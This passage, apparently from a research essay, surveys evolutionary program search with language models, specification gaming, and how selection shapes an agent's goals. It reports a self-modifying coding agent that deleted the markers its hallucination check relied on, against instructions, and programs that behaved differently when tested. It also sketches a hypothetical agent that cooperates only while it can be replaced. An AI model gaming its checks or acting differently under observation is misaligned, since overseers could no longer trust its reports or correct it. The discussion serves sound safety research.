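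AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of samples, drawn from stronger models. It matched or improved the best known results on about 95 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems, and improved parts of Google's computing systems.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the new procedure as the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. The language model changed a gradient-based optimisation program, which then found the procedure. The changes took 15 mutations, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The practical gain is small. Applied repeatedly to the blocks of large n by n matrices, the new procedure reduces the growth in work from about n^2.81 to n^2.79, and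 mathematicians already had methods with lower exponents.

DeepMind's researchers also removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. Results got worse without evolution, without the context in the prompt, without the ability to change the whole file, and with weaker models.

Other systems have since matched or passed several of AlphaEvolve's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matches or beats AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 benchmarks. AlphaEvolve's released arrangement of the 26 circles has radii that sum to 2.63586. A later system, EvoX, reached 2.63599 after at most 100 candidates from an inexpensive model.

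### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A search can also evolve the software that makes the changes. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model instructions and tools. The scaffold is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit its own scaffold.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. For most changes, such a proof is impossible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the changed agent solves more programming problems.

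The archive started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the search chose a parent from the archive. Any agent could be chosen, but an agent's chance rose with its score and fell with the number of working offspring it already had.

The chosen agent's language model examined the records of its test attempts and proposed one new feature. The agent then had to add that feature to its own code, which produced a new agent. The new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Testing happened in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, each agent first attempted 10 tasks. Those that could still edit code attempted another 50, and the most promising went on to 200.

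After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, so part of the gain on the 50 tasks was luck or a fit to those tasks.

The improvements were mostly to the agent's tools and workflow. Later versions could view part of a file and replace a specific piece of text, while the first version could only view or replace whole files. Later versions also made several attempts at a problem and had a language model pick the best one.

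Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions:

- In the version without self-modification, the first agent made all the changes throughout. Scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off.
- In the version without an archive, each change built on the latest agent that could still edit code. A bad change then made later improvements harder.

The full system did better than both reduced versions on each benchmark. The archive helped because the best line of agents temporarily declined twice, at iterations 4 and 56, when a new agent scored below its parent. Some populations in Avida similarly reached EQU through harmful mutations. Neither reduced version tests whether 80 independent modifications of the first agent, with only the best one kept, would have done as well as the full system.

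The improvements carried over to another language model and another benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model used during the search, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

The system could not change the language model's parameters, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Researchers also set the benchmark. Writers disagree about whether to call the process breeding or open evolution. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. In a separate experiment, an agent cheated on its test.

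### Stronger self-modifying agents

In SICA, another self-modifying agent, the best version so far makes the next change, so the search does not branch. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 17 to 53 per cent in 15 iterations. The Huxley–Gödel Machine does branch. It chooses parents by how well their descendants have performed, so an agent with a modest score can be chosen often if its descendants do well.

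The strongest result so far is from *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but gives the agent more evidence for each change. Earlier systems showed the agent a record of one failed attempt. The Mendel machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch. This resembles recombination, except that the agent has to work out what the other agent did better and write its own version instead of copying code.

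Both machines started from the same agent, which used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each had 24 modifications and 200 task evaluations. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. For the last three rows, Liu and colleagues tested the evolved agents on something new without changing them further.

| Test | First agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
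| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model | 45.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent evolved on Polyglot solved 96.9 per cent of all 225 Polyglot tasks. The Mendel machine's scores are the highest among the self-modifying agents that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists. They aren't directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores, because the newer language model solved far more tasks from the start.

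The Mendel machine's advantage over the Huxley machine is less certain than its improvement over the first agent. The advantage on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks out of 60, and the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs. A version of the Mendel machine without comparisons between branches scored 74.6 per cent on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley machine, although it had more evidence. Differences of a few points could therefore be due to chance.

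### Letting the agent experiment

In most evolutionary program searches, the model writes a candidate without running it. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave each of three islands a persistent agent that could write and run its own experiments before submitting a program. To measure how much the experiments helped, they also ran the system without them, keeping everything else the same, including the archive and the exchanges between islands.

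One task was online bin packing. The table shows the percentage by which the average number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum, so lower is better. Each figure is an average of five runs. The starting rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it, scored 6.6. OpenEvolve is an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve.

| Language model | AgenticEvolve | Experiments disabled | OpenEvolve |
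|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

AgenticEvolve also did best on new test cases and on a second task, job scheduling in a workshop. It tested 90 candidates per run, and in five of the six combinations of task and model it needed at most 20 evaluations to match what OpenEvolve achieved in 180 iterations. But experiments made each run several times as expensive. On bin packing, the version with experiments still did better at equal cost, while on job scheduling the version without them was ahead early on.

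One run shows how an agent's own analysis produced the gain. The agent, using GLM, generated 400 practice sequences and found that 58 per cent of the wasted space was in gaps too small for any item. It estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given the room left in it, and built a new packing rule from the estimate. This rule, the agent's first submission, scored 5.4, which was already better than the average final result of either comparison system with the same model. Selection had not yet chosen between any submissions on that island.

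Peng and colleagues also tested AgenticEvolve on twelve problems that required recovering an equation from data. It found the right structure for eleven, using 316 evaluations. With experiments disabled, it found six, using 3,988 evaluations. LLM-SR, which asks a model for one candidate at a time, found three, using 12,000. SR-Scientist, a single agent that analysed the data without an evolving population, found six at almost the same cost as AgenticEvolve. This suggests that the population helped, but each method had only one run per problem, and SR-Scientist and AgenticEvolve differed in other ways.

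In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further by letting one persistent agent revise the search itself, including the choice of parents, the archive and the diagnostic tools. They tested the system on 21 tasks, with at most 100 candidates each. On ten difficult optimisation problems from programming contests, Organon's average score was 2,479, compared with 2,056 for EvoX, the best of the other systems. It produced the fastest code on three of four tasks for graphics chips, but did worse than EvoX and ShinkaEvolve on two geometry problems.

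The agent revised its search on every task, usually for the first time after about four candidates. On one contest problem, it discovered that a faulty rule was keeping the five weakest programs. It corrected the rule and then recovered a discarded program that became an ancestor of the winner. Ahmed and colleagues leave controlled tests of the individual revisions to future work. The comparison limited the number of candidates but not the amount of computation, and the agent used some computation to analyse and revise the search.

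Evolution can also act on a model's reasoning. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extends each attempt at a problem step by step and also combines parts of different attempts. At the same time, the system works backwards from the goal, dividing it into smaller goals that it can check, and gives partial credit to attempts that meet some of them.

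Adding the method to ShinkaEvolve raised the average total radius on a circle-packing problem from 2.478 to 2.623, over three runs on the same budget. With three sizes of Qwen3 model, the method also beat taking the majority answer from repeated samples with the same amount of computing, by 1 to 3 percentage points on competition mathematics and 4 to 8 on programming.

The method also produced better training examples. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 4.0 to 2.1 per cent, because 93 per cent of its groups of answers contained no correct answer to learn from. Examples from the bidirectional search raised accuracy to 9.1 per cent, though each training step took nearly five times as long. In a separate test on logic puzzles, removing the smaller goals eliminated the advantage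 over ordinary training. Recombination needed partial credit to be useful, just as EQU evolved only when simpler functions were rewarded.

### How much selection contributes

If a language model can write a good program in one attempt, asking it many times and keeping the best result might work as well as evolution. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two methods. One samples independent programs from the same prompt. The other shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors and asks for more. Both methods use scores only to pick the final program, not to choose parents.

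On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the method that reused earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain. Both methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. In ten machine-learning competitions, the method that reused earlier programs matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system in six, while independent sampling did so in two. Reusing earlier programs can therefore help even when the search doesn't favour the best ones.

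How people set up the problem often mattered more than which method they used. On one of the mathematical problems, where a lower score is better, all the methods reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of solutions, all the methods reached 0.3482.

Comparing methods on one run each can also give the wrong winner. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks. On the cloud-transfer task, EvoX did worst of the three in a typical run, but its best run of 40 beat the best runs of the other two.

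The follow-up study on tokens, by Oved and colleagues, is the most careful comparison of evolution with independent sampling. Most researchers give each method the same number of proposals, but an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and grows as the search continues. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample. Oved and colleagues therefore compared the methods at equal token counts, after removing programs that exploited faults in the scoring. A ratio of 1 means evolution and sampling reached the same score.

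| Task | Tokens per proposal, relative to one sample | Evolution's score divided by sampling's |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points to avoid small triangles (the Heilbronn problem) | 6.0 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Cloud data transfers | 5.8 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Placing language models on servers | 4.8 | 1.00 |

Evolution's advantage was 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task. All three larger advantages were on the Heilbronn problem, where improving a good program keeps producing gains for a long time. These figures are conservative because the number of samples capped the budget at about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, when evolution was still improving and sampling had almost stopped improving. A small percentage can also matter in mathematics, where a tiny improvement may set a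 record.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks, reports more favourable results for evolution. With 64 proposals per run, the evolutionary searches kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. But the budget was again measured in proposals, so prompting alone may have received much less computation. Generating more candidates also isn't always the best use of tokens. Peng and colleagues cite a system, Vesper, that did better on a fixed budget when it reasoned longer about fewer candidates.

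Records of the searches help explain why selection often adds little. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The winning program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting program, and most of the other iterations did not contribute to it. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the search. The most common change was adjusting numerical constants, but redesigning the program or adding an outside library was more likely to raise the score. On the mathematical tasks, tuning the constants of one program from the middle of a run often matched the run's final result.

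Selection therefore helps most on tasks where good solutions need many successive improvements, and adds almost nothing where the model can already write a good program in one attempt.

### How many evaluations the search needs

Searches guided by language models test far fewer candidates than searches by random mutation:

| Search | Source of changes | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| Avida, with rewards for simpler functions | Random mutation | 12.2 million different genomes per population |
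| FunSearch | Small language models | Millions |
| AlphaEvolve | Stronger language models | Thousands |
| AgenticEvolve, bin packing | Agents that experiment | 90 per run |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | 80 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Coding agents | 24 |

The tasks are too different for these figures to give an exact speed-up. The equation problems come closest to a direct comparison. PySR, which changes formulas without a language model, recovered one of the twelve equations, and AgenticEvolve recovered eleven. Peng and colleagues don't report how many formulas PySR tried.

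Each candidate also takes much more computation. A model that uses 3 billion parameters for each token needs about 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, so a proposal of 25,000 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP. An Avida population of 3,600 programs over 16,000 generations has about 58 million program lifetimes. Even at 100,000 operations per lifetime, the run would take about 6 × 10^12 operations, or about 4% of the computation for one proposal. Language models reduce the number of evaluations needed, which matters most when each test is slow or expensive, but they don't necessarily reduce the total computation.

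These figures also leave out the computation used to train the model, although most of the knowledge in the final program comes from that training. Selection supplies very little information. If a program is the result of six successive changes, each chosen from 100 candidates, selection supplies at most 6 × log2(100), or about 40 bits, as much as five characters of plain text. The scores and error messages in the model's prompts also supply some information, but the rest of the program comes from the starting code, the prompt and the model's training on text and code that people wrote.

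Evolutionary program search therefore differs from the evolution of human intelligence, which had no such material to start from. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a language model that could already program, and human engineers already knew its best ideas, such as trying a problem several times and choosing the best answer. Its 80 iterations show how quickly selection can improve a scaffold around a capable model, but we can't infer from them how many iterations it would take to produce the model itself.

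## How the selection criterion departs from what its designer wanted

Selection acts on the measured score, so a designer's intention matters only as far as the score captures it. Qualities such as walking well are hard to calculate, so designers usually measure something simpler that normally accompanies them, such as speed. Selection can break that connection because it favours anything that raises the score.

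### Exploited fitness functions

Karl Sims first scored his simulated walkers by their average speed over ten seconds. This produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving for longer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures for jumping and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The next creatures had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher, and Krcah only learned why when he watched them.

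GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores candidates by the tests they pass. In one trial it had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as in order. Another fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the function then gave every candidate a perfect score.

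The fault can also lie in the simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The best controllers applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, so the simulated landing looked perfectly gentle.

In each case the exploit was probably easier to find than the intended solution. A creature can fall over without coordinating its joints, and returning an empty list takes far less code than sorting a list. The collection can't show how common such exploits are, because it contains 32 stories picked from 90 submissions for being surprising. Lehman and colleagues still think that a mismatch between the intended and actual criteria is the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers.

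### The Avida test environment

In one Avida experiment, a rule meant to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster favoured programs that hid their copying speed from the test. Avida's programs earn extra processor time for performing logic functions on numbers they read as input. Charles Ofria wanted to study how populations become robust to harmful mutations when the mutation rate is high, and improvements in copying speed would have confused the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

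Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they read those numbers, so they passed the test and then copied faster than their parents in the main population.

Faster mutants kept arising, and the rule deleted every one that ran fast in the test. The only fast mutants left to multiply were those that happened to behave differently in the test than outside it, so the programs needed no foresight for this.

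Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn the same way as those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some programs now performed the rewarded functions only part of the time, at random. A program that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test, and afterwards half of its copies would gain the extra speed. The test ran only when a mutation occurred, so a program needed to pass only once.

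The fix that worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent and delete any program that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors had. This rule applied to programs as they ran in the population, so behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating

Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents modify their own scaffolds. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used it to correct a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes made up tool calls and their results. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed without having run any.

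The scaffold added markers to its record whenever the model really used a tool. If those markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the check counted this as an invented result. An agent could score up to 2 points, the first for not inventing results and the second for using tools throughout.

Over 150 iterations, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 without tampering with the check, for example by deleting claims about tools that the model had not used. Another agent reached the perfect score after two modifications. It had removed the markers that the check looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing even though the model could still invent results.

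Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves. The agents cheated more often when they could see the code, though the published account gives no rates. Hiding it did not prevent this case, because the check relied on markers in the part of the program that the agent could edit.

### Muir's hens

Selection can also have unwanted effects even when the measurement is accurate and nothing exploits it. A single gene often affects several traits, so breeding for one trait shifts genetically correlated traits, whether or not the breeder measures them.

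Laying hens are a well-documented example. Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, so a hen's genes affect her cage mates as well as herself. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, combine the two effects for a group of n animals:

total effect = effect on the animal itself + (n − 1) × effect on each group mate

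Suppose a hen's genes add 20 days to her own life but take 5 days from each of her eight cage mates. The cage mates lose 40 days in total, so the group as a whole loses 20. A breeder who breeds from the hens that live longest will spread those genes, and the average hen will die sooner.

The geneticist William Muir tried selecting whole groups of hens instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed the daughters of each father together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a unit. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. The selected hens' mortality was by then close to the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens living alone.

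Those figures compare different years, and deaths from pecking vary greatly with living conditions. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison of three lines from the same commercial stock, housed in the same kinds of cage. A company had bred one line for about 20 more years by selecting individuals for their productivity in single cages.

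| Line | Eggs in single cages | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|
| Selected as individuals | Most | 89% |
| Selected as groups | Second | 20% |
| Unselected control | Fewest | 54% |

In shared cages, the group-selected hens laid the most eggs. The company's selection had worked as measured, but the company measured hens living alone, with no cage mates to injure, so the measurement could not include the harm. Death rates would be lower on most farms than in this experiment, because farmers trim hens' beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking, and Muir and colleagues did neither.

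Muir found a similar effect when breeding Japanese quail for weight. According to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, selection that ignored the birds' effects on each other did not increase weight over six generations, while deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. Selection that accounted for those effects increased weight by 0.52 grams per hatch. In flour beetles, selecting individuals to increase population size made the next generation's population smaller.

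Such side effects aren't always harmful. Ellen and colleagues report that mink that bite more are also bitten more, so breeding from the mink with the fewest bite marks should also reduce biting. They found no general pattern across species, so a breeder can't tell the direction of a side effect without measuring it.

### Why stronger selection makes the gap worse

Breeders also write the breeder's equation as a product of three quantities:

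response = intensity × accuracy × genetic spread

Intensity measures how strict the selection is, and genetic spread is the standard deviation of the total genetic effect. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and that total effect. If accuracy is negative, as it can be when hens are chosen individually from cages of unrelated birds, stricter selection moves the population faster in the wrong direction.

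Even a score with a positive correlation becomes more misleading as selection gets stricter. Suppose that

score = true quality + error

and that quality and error are independent, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1 in 1,000 of a bell curve averages 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen candidates have an average score of 3.37 × 1.41, or 4.76. Quality and error contribute equally, so their average quality is only 2.38 and the other 2.38 is error. Choosing by true quality would have given 3.37.

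Now suppose the score is accurate except for a bug that adds 10 points to one candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality. The table compares the averages among the chosen candidates in the two cases.

| Share kept | Quality, with bell-curve error | Error, with bell-curve error | Quality, with rare bug | Error, with rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 0.10 |
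| 1 in 100 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.43 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

With bell-curve error, stricter selection still improves quality, though the score increasingly overstates the improvement. With the bug, quality improves at first, then falls as candidates that exploit the bug take more of the places. When only 1 in 1,000 candidates is selected, those candidates fill every place, so the chosen group is no better than one picked at random, even though it has by far the highest score.

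Testing more variants also makes it more likely that one of them will find the bug. If each variant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with 100 variants, 63 per cent with 1,000 and over 99 per cent with 5,000.

Milder selection only delays the problem if offspring inherit the exploit. In a population of 1,000 with one exploiter, where the top tenth each leave ten copies, the exploiter is one of the 100 survivors in the first round. Its descendants make up 10 of the survivors in the second round and all 100 in the third. Luck doesn't build up like this, because a lucky candidate's copies are tested again without inheriting its luck.

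### Repeated and held-out tests

Repeating a measurement reduces the effect of luck. In the bell-curve example, averaging four independent tests would halve the standard deviation of the error and raise the average quality of the top 1 in 1,000 from 2.38 to 3.01. Organon, the agent that revises its own search, started ranking programs by repeated measurements on five tasks. On one of these, timings varied by about 5 per cent in either direction. Ahmed and colleagues report that the speed-up on that task rose from 3.29 to 5.93 times after the change, although the search also produced new programs in that time. Repetition would not help with the bug, which adds the same 10 points every time.

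On the programming-contest problems, Organon chose its programs using 50 public test cases. Its 20.5 per cent lead over the next-best system was measured on held-out private cases, which played no part in the selection. This shows that the improvements applied to new cases of the same problems, but not that they would carry over to a different kind of problem.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, measured how much of a gain remains on tasks increasingly unlike those used for selection. They evolved a scaffold around Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 tasks from a benchmark of legal work, then tested it on 40 other tasks from that benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work. Ordinary evolution raised the score by 3.4 points on the tasks used in the search, 2.0 on the held-out legal tasks and only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. Testing only on the held-out legal tasks would therefore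 have revealed just half of the shortfall.

Four earlier methods had similar trouble. All four raised the score on the search tasks, but two left the agent slightly worse on the other benchmarks than it was at the start. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several more studies in which such gains transferred only partly to new tasks.

A held-out test also loses its value if developers keep using its results to choose between versions, because it then becomes part of the selection criterion. And it can't reveal a fault it shares with the original test. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that 69 per cent of 45 self-improving systems relied on similar kinds of test, using a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key.

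### Several criteria

A designer who knows what the score leaves out can add it. Selecting hens by group accounted for pecking without anyone having to measure it. However, this method increases inbreeding because it chooses between whole families.

It was also harder to apply in a commercial breeding programme. Ellen and colleagues describe one in which breeders chose hens by how long their relatives survived in family cages. In the three generations that allowed a comparison, hens bred for high survival lived 26 to 29 days longer than hens bred for low survival. Compared with an unselected control, the high-survival hens lived 13 days longer in the first generation and 19 days longer in the sixth, but 12 days less in the fifth. Information about survival came late in a hen's life, so the breeders had to choose many parents before they had much of it.

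Breeders who use separate criteria must also decide how much weight to give each one. Muir weighted the two kinds of effect in quail and got much better results than ordinary selection gave, but they fell short of the theoretical prediction, probably because the estimates used to set the weights contained errors.

In software, an added criterion may have its own loophole. When researchers limited how much processor time GenProg's programs could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

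### Penalties on benchmark-specific changes

Xia and colleagues tried to stop evolution from fitting a scaffold too closely to its benchmark. A language model reads each proposed change and rejects any that contains task names, answers or logic specific to the benchmark. This happens before testing, so a rejected change can't earn an inflated score.

Other rules guard against lucky scores and waste. The system limits how many edits a candidate can combine and tightens this limit as the search goes on. It estimates random variation in scores by testing the original scaffold repeatedly, and rejects candidates that fall too far below the best score so far. A candidate that uses more computation must improve the score enough to justify the extra computation, and parts that stop producing gains are considered for removal.

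| Scaffold | Tasks used in the search | Held-out legal tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Evolved without the rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Evolved with the rules | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The rules reduced the gain on the search tasks by two thirds but increased the gain on the other benchmarks from 0.6 to 3.9 points. A developer who looked only at the search score would have chosen the wrong scaffold. Language models grade some of these benchmarks, so an agent might have gained points by writing in a style those models favour. But the method also raised scores by 4.3 points on an unfamiliar set of engineering tasks graded by simulations and automatic checks.

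Xia and colleagues removed the rules only in groups, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the ban on benchmark-specific changes. Without the rules for accepting candidates, the average on the other benchmarks fell to 41.0, and without the rules for proposing them it fell to 41.9. None of the rules compares the benchmarks with what the designer wants, so a change that exploited a weakness common to many benchmarks could satisfy all the rules.

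### Human review

People found many of the exploits in this section by looking at what had evolved instead of at its score. Krcah watched his creatures, and researchers inspected GenProg's broken programs by hand. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a record of every modification, so a reviewer can see which change removed the markers. Review can therefore catch exploits that a score doesn't reveal, but nobody knows how many the reviewers overlooked. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex for people to understand.

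Whoever reviews evolved solutions needs to know what the score left out. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used evolution to infer how underground rock was arranged from the echoes of controlled explosions. They were delighted with the high scores until an expert looked at the results, which were chaotic piles of angular blocks that no geologist would accept.

Correcting one fault in a selection criterion doesn't guarantee that the next search will produce what the designer wanted. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model. The next results violated a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

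## What goals selection leaves inside an agent

Even if a score captures exactly what the designer wants, the designer can't tell from it what the selected agent wants, because selection acts on behaviour and agents with different goals can behave the same way.

Take three agents that repair software. Each receives a program with a bug, and an accurate test awards a point only if the bug has gone. The "task-seeker" wants working software. The "score-seeker" wants points. The "planner" wants to run a project of its own one day, and expects developers to give more computing power to agents that pass. Working software is the task-seeker's final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, while the planner fixes bugs only as a means to something else. All three fix every bug and earn full marks, so selection copies them equally often. In other situations they would behave differently:

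| Situation | Task-seeker | Score-seeker | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is accurate | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug |
| The test is easy to fool | Fixes the bug | Fools the test | Does whatever is likelier to get it chosen |
| There is no test | Fixes the bug | Has no reason to fix the bug | Fixes the bug if someone might notice |
| Developers can no longer replace the agent | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug if it still earns points | Starts its own project |

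More varied tests can rule out some unwanted goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so moving it around during training would have exposed the mistake. More varied tests don't rule out a score-seeker, which will do whatever they reward, or a planner, as long as it still needs developers to choose it.

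Selection can favour one of the three only if their scores differ. Working out what a test rewards takes computing time, so a limit on that time could favour the task-seeker, while any flaw in the test favours the score-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward is only one of several goals that would lead an agent to do whatever gets it selected, and that it has no special advantage over the others.

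If the scores are equal, the outcome depends partly on what the agent was like before. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They started with two identical language models. They trained one on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux, by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. Then they trained both on the same statements of those preferences. The first model went on to take pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. Since the second stage of training was the same for both, it can't have determined which value each model acquired.

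### People and reproduction

Humans are the usual example of agents whose goals differ from what they were selected for. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An animal acts on dispositions that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not they help it reproduce now. Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to people interested in AI with his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*.

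According to the LessWrong Wiki, if taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* similarly argues that evolution gave people hunger, and each person works out how to satisfy it, for instance by opening the fridge.

Contraception is the clearest evidence that selection did not give humans the goal of having as many descendants as possible. For most of human history sex led to children, so selection could favour sexual desire and affection for children without giving anyone that goal. Hundreds of millions of people now use reliable contraceptives, knowing that they prevent pregnancy. A man whose final goal was to have the most genetic descendants would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, but very few men do.

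Population size is a poor guide to what people want, which weakens the reply that humans have nevertheless reproduced extremely well. The population has grown from fewer than ten million before agriculture to more than eight billion now, and many people still want children. But farming and medicine explain much of that growth, and in more than half of the world's countries women now have too few children to maintain the population. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, also points out that fitness isn't the number of offspring an individual happens to have, and that a feature is an adaptation only if its design gave an advantage over the alternatives.

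The reply is right, though, that agents with other goals can keep producing the result that selection favoured for a very long time. Humans did so until they invented a way to get what they wanted without producing that result.

### The objective in training and the objective acquired

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave this distinction its standard terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A training process such as gradient descent is a "base optimiser" because it searches for a program that does well on a "base objective", such as a test score. If the program it finds also searches among possible actions for the best one by some standard, that program is a "mesa-optimiser" and its standard is the "mesa-objective". A trained program may instead consist of habits that involve no search, in which case it isn't a mesa-optimiser. In their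 comparison with biology, natural selection is the base optimiser and people are mesa-optimisers.

"Outer alignment" means choosing a base objective that matches the designer's intention. Outer alignment failed when a program earned full marks by returning an empty list. "Inner alignment" means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. If the coin-collecting agent was really searching for ways to move right, inner alignment failed, because there was nothing wrong with rewarding the agent for coins.

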